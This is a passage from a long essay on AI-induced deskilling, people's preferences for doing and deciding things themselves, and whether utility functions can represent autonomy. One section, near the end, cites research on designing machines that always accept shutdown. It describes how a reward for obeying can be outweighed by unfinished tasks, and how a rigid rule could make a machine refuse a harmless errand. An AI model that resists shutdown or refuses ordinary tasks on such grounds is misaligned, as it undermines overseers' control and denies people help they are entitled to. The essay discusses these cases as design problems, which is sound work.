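A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a stand-in for adenomas. Six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, there was no significant change from before AI to after it, so these figures do not establish that the less experienced doctors kept part of their gain.

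Pedersen and colleagues also lacked a group that never had AI, and three of the newer doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even so, their results suggest that the loss estimated in the Polish study is toward the high end of what is plausible. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The ranges overlap, so a modest loss would fit both studies.

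The doctors in Poland also still had the AI on other days, so they may have stayed in the habit of waiting for it to mark the screen, while those in Norway no longer had it. No one has tested this explanation, but it would suggest a lapse of attention that reverses once people stop relying on the tool. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes that study's results as reassuring.

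### Skill that outlasts the help

Some people are better at the task after AI help than they were before. In the best-known case, studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the number of issues call-centre workers resolved by about 15%, according to Shen and Tamkin. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that when the assistant was down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had kept at least some of what they had learned. Handling chats quickly is only part of the job, but the result is harder to dismiss than one from a short laboratory task because these workers had used AI in their ordinary work.

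*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial with undergraduates. The students learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI, then took tests without AI immediately and a week later. In the March 2026 version of the paper, access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60% of the group without AI. The gain was still there after a week. Students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more of it looking for information, which probably explains part of the gain.

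Other studies found small lasting gains or none. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people with less education did somewhat better on follow-up questions without AI if they had used it earlier. Better-educated participants who had used it did no worse. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because non-technical consultants could do data science with it but not after they lost access.

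An average can also hide opposite effects. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the documents they drafted with it. Senior lawyers who had used AI also did better than the comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average difference, but more of their scores were either good or poor. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

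### Help that teaches and help that replaces effort

A likely explanation for these mixed results is that learners build skill by doing certain parts of a task themselves. With fractions, those parts are choosing the steps and noticing mistakes. Learners still do this work when the help explains a step or checks an attempt, but not when it supplies the answer, unless they go back and work out why the answer is right.

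Differences in how people used AI fit this account. In Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly for direct answers, and 27% for hints or clarification. Those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split when they watched recordings of their programmers. Four who had the AI write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and took only two or three minutes longer on the tasks. Two who let the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood, averaged 86%.

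These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because people chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect how able or interested they already were. In Experiment 2, 37 people had the assistant but said they had not used it, so they worked much as the control group did. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Ignoring the assistant is unlikely to have taught them more about fractions. They were probably better or keener to begin with, even though a short test beforehand had shown no significant difference. The same kind of selection could make asking for answers look more harmful than it is.

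Experiments that randomly assign the kind of help people get provide better evidence. In the Turkish school, the ordinary chat did measurable harm but the tutoring version did not. The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers, but the analysis of the chat's mistakes suggests that accuracy was not the main reason. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested help with mathematics problems on 274 people. Those who got the ChatGPT version improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. Fan also cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. They did all of the practising themselves, while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, enough to put an average person ahead of about five-sixths of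 an untrained group.

Withholding more help is not always better, though. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, some students got AI feedback telling them what to change, and others got only reflective questions about their work. Students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work. Novices often did not know what to do with a reflective question. Feedback that combined the two was best at getting students to revise, although students can revise work without learning from it.

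Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure effort itself. They gave 124 people puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with AI help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the place of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point from the player's score. By varying the deduction, the researchers could make help more or less tempting without changing its quality.

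All three groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. That order fits the worry that AI help weakens learning, but the difference between cheap help and no AI could be due to chance. In the last round all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. At most, then, cheap help slowed people's improvement without leaving them worse than they started.

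People who worked alone longer before asking for help, or who never asked, gained more skill. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. After Wu and colleagues accounted for starting ability, the number of requests was almost unrelated to how much people improved. People chose how long to work before asking, so these are again associations, but they suggest that how often someone uses AI is a poor measure of whether it is harming them.

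Yao looked for the same difference among competitive programmers, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of correction. Among users with no link to the elite contests, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. He found no significant slowdown among those who had qualified for elite contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Recent entrants to the main university contest whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to do better there, though the evidence was borderline.

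Yao thinks that qualifying rounds without AI select for people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice. That is plausible, but strong programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI. Codeforces ratings also measure skill relative to other users, so they would not show a decline if AI made all users a little weaker.

Chess players can train with a far stronger machine and still do the thinking themselves. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced a human opponent, so players still had to find every move themselves, and they had no computer help in tournaments.

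### Minutes to months, and one skill at a time

Most of the trials tested people soon after taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's about an hour. A test that soon can't distinguish a lasting loss from a brief slump, or from annoyance that the assistant has gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also says that the results of Liu, Bastani, Shen and their colleagues do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. The longest delay in any trial described here is 45 days. Fan reports that Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after that delay, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. So at least some of the harm to learning can last for weeks.

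Nobody has measured how the effect builds up. To test the assumptions about fading skill in Ruth's example, researchers would have to vary how many months people relied on AI, then let them practise without it and measure how quickly they recovered. No study described here did this. Liu and colleagues say the effect they found might grow or fade with daily use. The speed of recovery matters because people would hardly be trapped by a loss they could repair with a fortnight's practice.

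There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the effects. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet the minimum standard for reliably detecting an effect. An analysis of studies in mathematics education found signs that researchers and journals had published favourable results more readily than others. Together, the colonoscopy studies included thousands of patients but only 32 doctors.

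Each study also measures only one skill or a few closely related ones. People who do worse at fractions may still judge other things as well as before, and a doctor whose detection rate holds steady may no longer notice when a hospital's policy is wrong. The skip button comes closest to measuring readiness to act, which is part of enfeeblement. But somebody who skips a fraction problem in a survey that pays $2.60 may be saving their effort for something they care about.

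None of these studies measures whether people direct their own lives. To measure that, researchers would need to follow Ruth and other shop owners for years, some with an assistant and some without. They would need to record who first suggested a second shop, whether the owner could explain why she wanted or rejected it, and what she did when the assistant was unavailable for a month.

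## What people value in doing and deciding for themselves

Losing the skill of pricing a cake harms Ruth only if she had a use for the skill or cared about having it. If she wanted only correct prices, the assistant supplies them and she doesn't need the skill. But people also have *process preferences*, which are preferences about how a result comes about, including who does the work and who decides. These preferences can go unsatisfied even when a person gets every result she asked for.

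### Four kinds of process preference

People sometimes want to do a thing themselves, as when a father spends an afternoon making his daughter's birthday cake although he could buy a better one. They may also want to make the decision themselves. Parents expect to name their baby, and they would be upset to find that an uncle had already registered a name, even one they liked.

People may also want to stay able to do things they rarely do. A woman whose husband does nearly all the driving takes the car out on Sundays to keep in practice. They may also want their aims to be their own. A student applying to medical school hopes she is doing it because medicine matters to her, not because a careers app has nudged her towards it since she was fourteen.

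A person can have any of these without the others. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software does the walking but makes none of the decisions, while an architect's client can make many decisions about a building without doing any of the construction. Ruth probably had no process preference about the flour order, but she might well want to decide about a second shop and have the letter to her brother be in her own words.

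People can easily mistake a practical reason for a process preference. If the woman drives on Sundays only to be ready in case her husband falls ill, she wants a backup, and a perfectly reliable taxi would do just as well. One test is to ask whether she would still want to drive if the help could never fail or be withdrawn. Many people would answer yes about some things and no about others, and some would not know.

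### Why nobody can climb a mountain for someone else

A helicopter can give Ruth the view from a summit, but it cannot satisfy her wish to climb the mountain. No improvement in the helicopter would change this, because she wants to climb it herself.

People also value deciding for themselves. Suppose an assistant could predict perfectly which name Ruth would choose for her baby, and registered it while she slept. The baby would have the name Ruth would have picked, but she would have lost the chance to pick it. That loss is permanent, whereas someone who takes a helicopter up a mountain can still climb it next summer.

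Handing over a decision is itself a decision, so a person who says "I like to make my own decisions" could mean that they want to make each one themselves or that they want the final say over who makes it. Ruth chose to let the assistant set her prices and can take the job back, so she has the final say, but she does not set the prices herself.

The wish to remain able differs because it concerns a person's condition, not what she does. One trip in the passenger seat has almost no effect on the Sunday driver's ability to drive. As things are, people keep most abilities only by using them, so a machine that always acts in their place will eventually frustrate the wish. But the wish itself is compatible with staying able effortlessly. Aims of one's own are harder to supply from outside, because whether an aim is Ruth's own depends partly on how she came to have it.

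A machine can still help someone who wants to climb a mountain herself. It can teach her to use an ice axe, or remove other obstacles by minding her bakery for the weekend and driving her to the start of the path. It can also watch the weather and call for rescue if she falls, or it can leave her alone.

Help can take away part of what a climber values. A teacher who calls out every foothold takes over most of the climb. Some climbers think bottled oxygen removes part of the challenge, while others use it without hesitation. A rescue drone overhead would spoil the day for someone who wanted to rely on nobody. The right amount of help depends on what the climber wants from the experience, and knowing which summit she wants to reach isn't enough to determine that.

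### Difficulty and achievement

One reason people may want to do something themselves, even when the result is no better, is that it can then be an achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some product. The process is difficult if it takes enough effort, and competent if the person understands well enough how her actions bring the product about, rather than just getting lucky. The product may be useful, such as a vaccine, or it may be worth nothing apart from the process. Bradford thinks much of the value lies in the process, where a person exercises her will and reason to an unusual degree.

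The helicopter passenger makes no effort. Ruth does cause the customer to hear a price when she reads out a quotation, but the price is not her achievement because she doesn't understand it well enough to explain it.

Effort is an awkward measure of achievement. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but her achievement is no smaller, presumably because of her years of training. Someone who does sums in Roman numerals makes them harder without achieving more. Yet walking up a mountain that has a cable car is also harder than it needs to be, and most people do not think it silly. Perhaps extra difficulty counts only if it calls on abilities worth having, but it isn't easy to say which abilities those are.

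Philosophers who write about automation use the term "achievement gap" for workers' loss of opportunities to achieve something when machines take over. This can happen even if nobody loses a job. A machine may take over the part of the work that made the product valuable and leave people to maintain the equipment. It may make the work so easy that it takes little commitment. Or it may weaken the link between what the worker does and the result. The engineers who built AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, achieved a great deal, but they did not find its winning moves.

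A gap in one task does not necessarily mean fewer achievements overall. If the assistant's help with the flour gives Ruth time to attempt a cake she could not have managed before, she has gained. Whether people gain this way depends on what they do with the freed time and whether machines can already do the task they turn to next.

People also want to do many things themselves that aren't achievements. Reading a child a bedtime story takes little effort, and a parent who wants to read it isn't trying to achieve anything. Ruth's apology to her brother may be only three short lines, but it matters that she wrote them because the apology is supposed to come from her.

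### Chess and Go after the machines won

People still play chess although machines play it better, and tournament organisers disqualify anyone who gets moves from a program. A player could win every game that way, so players must want to find the moves themselves, not only to win. They use computers to train and to catch cheats, but not to choose moves during a game.

Lee Sedol, a Go player who had won 18 world titles, lost 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. He said that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top. He was still free to find every move himself, but he had also wanted to be the best, which he could not be while a stronger player existed, human or machine.

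The survival of chess is good evidence that people can want to do something that machines do better, but we can learn little from it about work. Nobody outside the game needs the winning move, whereas a customer does need the right price for a wedding cake. Chess players have also agreed to keep machines out of their games, and no such agreement protects a baker who does her own pricing from a competitor that uses software.

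### What people give up to decide, and what they pay for what they made

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from any better result they expect from it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants play in pairs for real money. One person in each pair began with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. That person could keep the right or hand it to the partner, and had to state the minimum effort they would require from the partner to hand it over.

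At that level of effort, keeping the decision and giving it up should have seemed equally good. Each option amounted to a lottery between a high payment and a low one. The researchers later asked the same people to put a cash value on both lotteries, with no decision attached. If people had cared only about money, the two values would have matched. Instead, the lottery that came with giving up the decision was worth about 17% more on average, so people were willing to forgo that difference to keep control. A large majority of participants placed some value on the decision itself.

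This is the most direct evidence that people want to decide, because the method separates that wish from confidence in one's own judgement. But the participants handed their decisions to another person with interests of their own, so some of the 17% may reflect a dislike of depending on someone else, which people might feel less or more with a machine. The decisions also concerned laboratory projects that participants had no history with. People might want much more in return for giving up the choice of a baby's name, and nothing for giving up the choice of flour.

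The 17% figure also suggests why a real preference for deciding may not show in what people do. If it carried over to ordinary life, an average person would hand over any decision that a machine could make, say, 30% better. That would be the right choice by her own preferences, but she would still be giving up something she valued. Bartling and colleagues also priced only one decision at a time, and someone who would sell any single decision at that price might refuse to sell all of them.

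The best-known evidence that people value making things themselves comes from *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). The paper opens with the story of instant cake mixes, which American housewives resisted when they appeared in the 1950s because they made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and the mixes then sold better, though Norton and colleagues say there were probably several reasons.

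In one experiment with 52 students, some assembled a plain black storage box and others inspected an identical one already assembled. Each could then bid for the box with their own money. The builders bid 78 cents on average, 63% more than the 48 cents the others bid. In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for pieces folded by experts.

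People valued what they built more when they finished it. Those who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, 84 cents against 42. Among those who built a set and then took it apart, the difference was small enough to be chance. In another experiment, people who finished assembling a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. Mochon, Norton and Ariely, in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, attribute people's higher bids for their own work to a feeling of competence.

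These experiments show that people will pay more for an object after building it, but not quite that they want to build. The researchers told people to build, and nobody paid for the chance. When 14 students folded cranes and guessed what an average student would bid for them, their guesses averaged 21 cents, about the same as their own bids of 19 cents. So they may have overestimated the quality of their cranes. Someone with a true process preference can be glad she folded a crane even if she admits it is lopsided.

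### Handing things over gladly

People also give up many tasks and decisions without regret. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with an AI assistant used it mainly to get answers, and some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers used AI even when they were supposed to work without it. Most of them presumably wanted to finish a paid task and did not particularly care about doing it themselves. There is nothing wrong with that, since people who insisted on doing everything themselves would have no time for the things they most wanted to do.

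People may feel differently about work that is supposed to contain their own ideas. Sarah Baldeo studied 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada doing simulated workplace tasks, according to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking* (2026). Those who relied heavily on AI were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking" for them. They had less confidence in their own reasoning and felt less ownership of their ideas. Those who edited, questioned or rejected the AI's suggestions felt more confidence and ownership.

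These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a person who is sure of her own reasoning has more reason to argue with a machine. People can also feel that an idea is theirs without having thought of it. Someone who changes a few words in the assistant's plan, for example, may feel like its author without having decided anything important in it.

The same report quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, on why people might accept being less efficient in order to practice. There are easier ways to move weights up and down than lifting them by hand, he says, but people lift them to keep their muscle. They want to remain able, and some pay for a gym so they can do physical work that no one needs done.

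### The experience machine

The most famous argument that people want to do things, and not merely to have them, is a thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Scientists put a person in a tank and stimulate her brain to give her any experiences she likes. She would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know she was in the tank. Nozick expects that most people would refuse to plug in for life. His first explanation is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also says they want to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with something deeper than what other people have constructed. In a 1989 version, he adds that people want to actually make choices, not just seem to.

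Nozick was arguing against the idea that nothing matters in a life except how it feels from the inside. But people might refuse to plug in because it would be a huge change, rather than for the reasons he gives. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario, telling students that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value real life, most should want to leave.

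De Brigard asked groups of about 24 students three versions of his question, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reports their answers. Later surveys tried to be fairer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside, and had enjoyed his time in the machine more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to offering the machine directly and varied what happened to the person's family and friends.

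| Survey | The choice | Chose real life |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Plug in, as Nozick described it | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Weijers, students | For a stranger who has lived in both, with the machine more enjoyable | 45% |
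| Rowland | For a stranger, with both lives equally happy | 90% |
| Weijers, online | Plug in alone | 58% |
| Weijers, online | Plug in when family and friends have plugged in too | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. He still held a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he added aversion to risk. The bias probably explains part of the result, since far fewer people chose real life when choosing it meant a change. But the prison figure mostly reflects a dislike of prison, and leaving the machine would have meant leaving everyone they knew. The last two rows suggest that much of the refusal is due to other people, because the share choosing real life fell by 26 percentage points once the loved ones were in machines of their own.

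Of Rowland's 81 participants, 73 chose real life, which suggests that something besides happiness and familiarity matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that he did not let anyone answer that the lives were equally good. The objection is fair, but he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Even a slight preference could decide between equally happy lives, however. When the machine offered a much more enjoyable life, slightly more than half of the students in the earlier survey chose it for the stranger.

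None of this shows how much people value doing or deciding in particular, because a person in the tank loses her actions, her choices, her friends and her contact with the world all at once, and people may refuse because of any of these losses. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that a machine could offer her better options and let her choose among them, rather than play her life to her like a film, so she would still exercise a kind of free will.

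Weijers came close to testing whether that matters when he reworded his question about the stranger. An earlier version said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% of 124 students chose the machine. The later version said that people only felt as if they did, and about 55% chose it. The difference is in the direction Nozick would expect, but chance could easily have produced one that small.

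Hindriks and Douven replaced the tank with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of people accepted the pill, compared with 29% for the tank. More people may have accepted the pill because they would still live among real people and do real things, but a pill is also less strange than a tank.

Nozick also imagined other machines, which get less attention. A "transformation machine" would make a person into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. It could satisfy the wish to remain able to do something, without requiring any practice. A "result machine" "produces in the world any result you would produce". Ruth's assistant resembles this one far more than it resembles the tank. Her cakes really do have prices and her brother really does get a letter, but she no longer has a part in either. None of the surveys in the table covered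 such a machine, so they don't show how many people would turn it down. Nozick gives no separate argument against it, saying only that what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us".

Suppose someone has no wish to do or decide anything herself and is content with the results. If only her preferences count, she loses nothing by using the result machine. But Nozick wrote in 1989 that a connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it. Bramble takes this to mean that the thought experiment also counts against theories that a good life consists in getting what one wants.

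## Whether a utility function can represent the value of autonomy

Whether a ranking of preferences can express what Ruth has lost depends on what it ranks. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. An outcome can be defined narrowly or broadly. Suppose Ruth's father has died and she will speak at his funeral. She could spend three evenings writing the eulogy, or the assistant could write one in seconds, and the two texts would happen to be identical.

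If outcomes are end results, Ruth has only one outcome to rank, in which she reads those words to those mourners. A function of end results must give that outcome the same number whoever wrote the words, so it cannot represent a preference for writing them. One could add Ruth's memory of the three evenings to the end result, but then a false memory of writing the eulogy would count for as much as a true one, as in Nozick's experience machine.

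### Results and histories

A *history* is a whole course of events, including who did what. A utility function over histories can assign 8 to the one in which Ruth writes the eulogy and 3 to the one in which the assistant does. If there are finitely many histories, such a function exists whenever Ruth can compare any two of them, even if only to say that she is indifferent, and her preferences do not run in a circle. Anyone could then order the histories from worst to best and number them.

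If only the order matters, 2 and 1 would do as well as 8 and 3. The sizes of the numbers matter when Ruth faces risks and ranks gambles by their average utility, as the standard theory of choice under risk requires. Suppose having no eulogy is worth 0, and Ruth might not finish hers in time. If she has a 40% chance of finishing, trying is worth 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, which is more than the 3 for the assistant's text, so she should try. If the chance is 35%, trying is worth only 2.8, so she should take the assistant's text.

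Russell's two films of whole lives are histories in this sense. Working systems often have less room for preferences about how things come about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that AI researchers commonly use a *reward function*, which gives a number to each moment according to the present state of the world, s, and the action taken, a. The value of a history is the sum:

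U(history) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

A sum like this can reward Ruth for writing while she writes, but it can reward her for keeping a promise only if the description of the present state includes the promise. If she promised her father that the words would be her own, reading out a machine's text breaks that promise, yet the scene at the lectern looks the same as it would if she had promised nothing. A designer has to decide to record the promise and who wrote the text. A machine's objective can therefore leave out autonomy because of a decision about what to record, even if nobody judged autonomy unimportant.

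The economics paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, which are end results alone, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which also include how the result came about and who chose it. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it himself. When he chooses a worse chair, he may still be choosing what he ranks highest, because grabbing the best chair and being given it at the host's insistence are different comprehensive outcomes.

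Comprehensive outcomes complicate the usual tests of consistency. The guest takes the stool when offered one armchair and a stool, but takes an armchair when there are two, because he is no longer depriving anyone. Standard models of choice rule this out, since removing the armchair he did not take should not change his choice. The inconsistency disappears if taking the last armchair and taking one of two are different outcomes, but an observer has to understand manners to know that they are.

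### Options that Ruth may never use

Ruth may also care about what she could do, even if she never does it. On the simplest economic account, a set of options is worth as much as its best option, so losing the others leaves her no worse off. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose between sets of options now and pick one item later. He allowed two sets combined to be worth more than either alone, and showed that people who choose this way act as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

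Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that next spring she will want to expand the business or will want a quiet life.

| What she can choose next spring | Value if she wants to expand | Value if she wants quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a second shop | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the shop she has | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Either | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Keeping both options is worth 3 units more than having either alone. If Ruth loses the skills she would need for a second shop, she is 3 units worse off today, even if she turns out to want quiet. People therefore have a preference-based reason to stay able to do things they rarely do.

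But this kind of flexibility is a form of insurance, which a machine can also provide. An assistant that could tell next spring what Ruth wanted and arrange the right number of shops would also give her 10 half the time and 8 the other half. Kreps's measure gives value to keeping options open, but not to Ruth choosing between them herself. If she were certain today that she would want to expand, the other option would be worth nothing to her.

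Standard versions of this theory also cannot separate a person's future tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have, as Sadowski (2013) observes in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. Suppose Ruth thought there was only a 20% chance that she would want to expand, but every value in that column was 2.5 times as high, and every value in the next column was 0.625 times as high. The averages would not change, so someone observing her choices between sets of options could not tell a likely wish from an unlikely but more intense one. Sadowski gets around this by letting the choice between sets depend on publicly observable events, such as whether the premises next door come up for rent.

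Other economists have tried to measure freedom of choice directly, without treating it as insurance. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three rules that each look reasonable:

1. Two sets that contain one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers any choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

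The only ranking without cycles that satisfies all three rules ranks sets by how many options they contain. Bread alone and cake alone are equal under the first rule. They stay equal under the third when pie is added to both, so bread-or-pie equals cake-or-pie. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size are equal, and the second rule puts larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this measure of freedom naive.

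On Monday, Ruth can open a second shop or keep only the one she has. On Tuesday, the assistant takes over that decision and offers her a choice of blue, green or grey for the border of the price list. If we measure freedom by counting options, Ruth has become freer, because she now has three options instead of two. By this measure, a machine could take over every important decision in her life and still make her freer by offering her enough trivial choices.

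The first rule causes much of the trouble. Sen objected that a man who may only hop home on one leg is less free than a man who may only walk home normally, although each has one option. The natural repair is to count an option only if a reasonable person might prefer it to the others available, but this contradicts the first rule. Under the repair, adding walking to a set that contained only hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to a set that contained only walking leaves freedom unchanged. Having both options therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone but the same freedom as walking alone, which is impossible if hopping alone and walking alone offer equal freedom, as the first rule requires.

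Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, therefore weaken the first rule. They call an option essential to a set if the person would be less free without it. To compare two sets, they pool them and count how many of the pool's essential options came from each. This rule ignores options that add nothing, but its rankings can be circular. Suppose Ruth may choose one gift from a set, and toy keyboards add nothing for anyone who could have a piano. Three different toy keyboards rank above a bicycle and a telescope, by 3 to 2. The bicycle and telescope rank above the piano, by 2 to 1. The piano ranks above the three toy keyboards, by 1 to 0.

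No utility function can represent a ranking of option sets that runs in a circle, because each set would need a higher number than the next and the last would need a higher number than the first. Puppe and Xu find that their rule avoids such circles only under very restrictive conditions, and they suggest that a sound measure of freedom needs more information, such as how different the options are.

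Giving each option a weight and adding up the weights would avoid circular rankings. The second shop might count for 50 and a border colour for 0.1. But somebody has to set the weights, and the obvious guide is what Ruth cares about, so her preferences become part of the measure of her freedom. A utility function over histories can include this measure by treating the options she had at each point as part of what happened.

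### Autonomy that no convenience can outweigh

If a utility function adds up weights, enough small conveniences can outweigh a person's autonomy, which some people will dislike. If Ruth's control over her own life counts for 100 and each small convenience counts for 2, then 51 conveniences outweigh it. Raising the weight of her control to 1,000 only raises the number needed to 501.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ran into the same problem with a different value: that of a machine always shutting down when told to. A fixed bonus for obeying fails once the machine has enough unfinished tasks, because their combined value exceeds the bonus. An infinite bonus also fails. Infinity plus 5 and infinity plus 9 are both infinity, so good and bad ways of doing the machine's work would get the same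 utility.

Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility, a list of numbers compared the way a dictionary orders words. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. If the first number is Ruth's autonomy and the second is her convenience, then (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 9) beats (1, 5). Mathematicians call a ranking like this *non-Archimedean* because no amount of convenience can make up for any loss of autonomy.

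Ranking histories by autonomy first, and by convenience only when autonomy is equal, captures the thought that no amount of convenience is worth a person's autonomy. But if autonomy and convenience can both vary continuously, no utility function that assigns each history a single real number can represent this ranking. Each level of autonomy would need its own separate stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of convenience, and there are too many levels of autonomy for all the stretches to fit.

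A finely graded first number also means that the second rarely affects the choice, since exact ties are uncommon. If keeping her own diary raised Ruth's autonomy from 0.7000 to 0.7001, she would have to keep it even if the assistant could save her ten hours a week. The first number could instead record only whether she still has enough autonomy, with options that meet this threshold ranked by convenience. But then a loss of autonomy that leaves her above the threshold doesn't affect the ranking, and somebody has to set the threshold.

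Risk causes the worst difficulty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with infinitely weighty reasons are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Ruth's case illustrates all three. Almost any help carries a tiny chance of weakening her hold on her life. If the rule gives priority to avoiding even a tiny chance, she must refuse a spellchecker. If it covers only losses that are certain, it never applies, because no single act of help is certain to take away her autonomy. Suppose instead that the rule applies to risks above 1%. Ruth may then accept 100 kinds of help that each carry an independent risk of 0.9%, although together they carry a risk of about 60%. Yet she would have to refuse the same 100 if they came as a package. She first got into difficulty in much the same way, through steps that each looked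 too small to matter.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a machine with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some chance of killing a person. They think absolute priority suits a shutdown instruction because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as they do by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Autonomy is much vaguer, so these reasons give little support for treating it in the same way. People also don't seem to give autonomy absolute priority in practice, at least in small matters. Participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment put a premium of about 17% on keeping a decision, whereas absolute priority would imply an unlimited premium.

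### A function that can fit any behaviour

A utility function over histories can represent a wish for autonomy partly because it can represent almost anything. This is a reason to distrust it, because a function that would fit whatever a person did doesn't explain why she did it. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may value apples more, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits her behaviour just as well. A function built the same way would fit Ruth's behaviour if she delegated every week, never delegated, or tossed a coin every Monday to decide.

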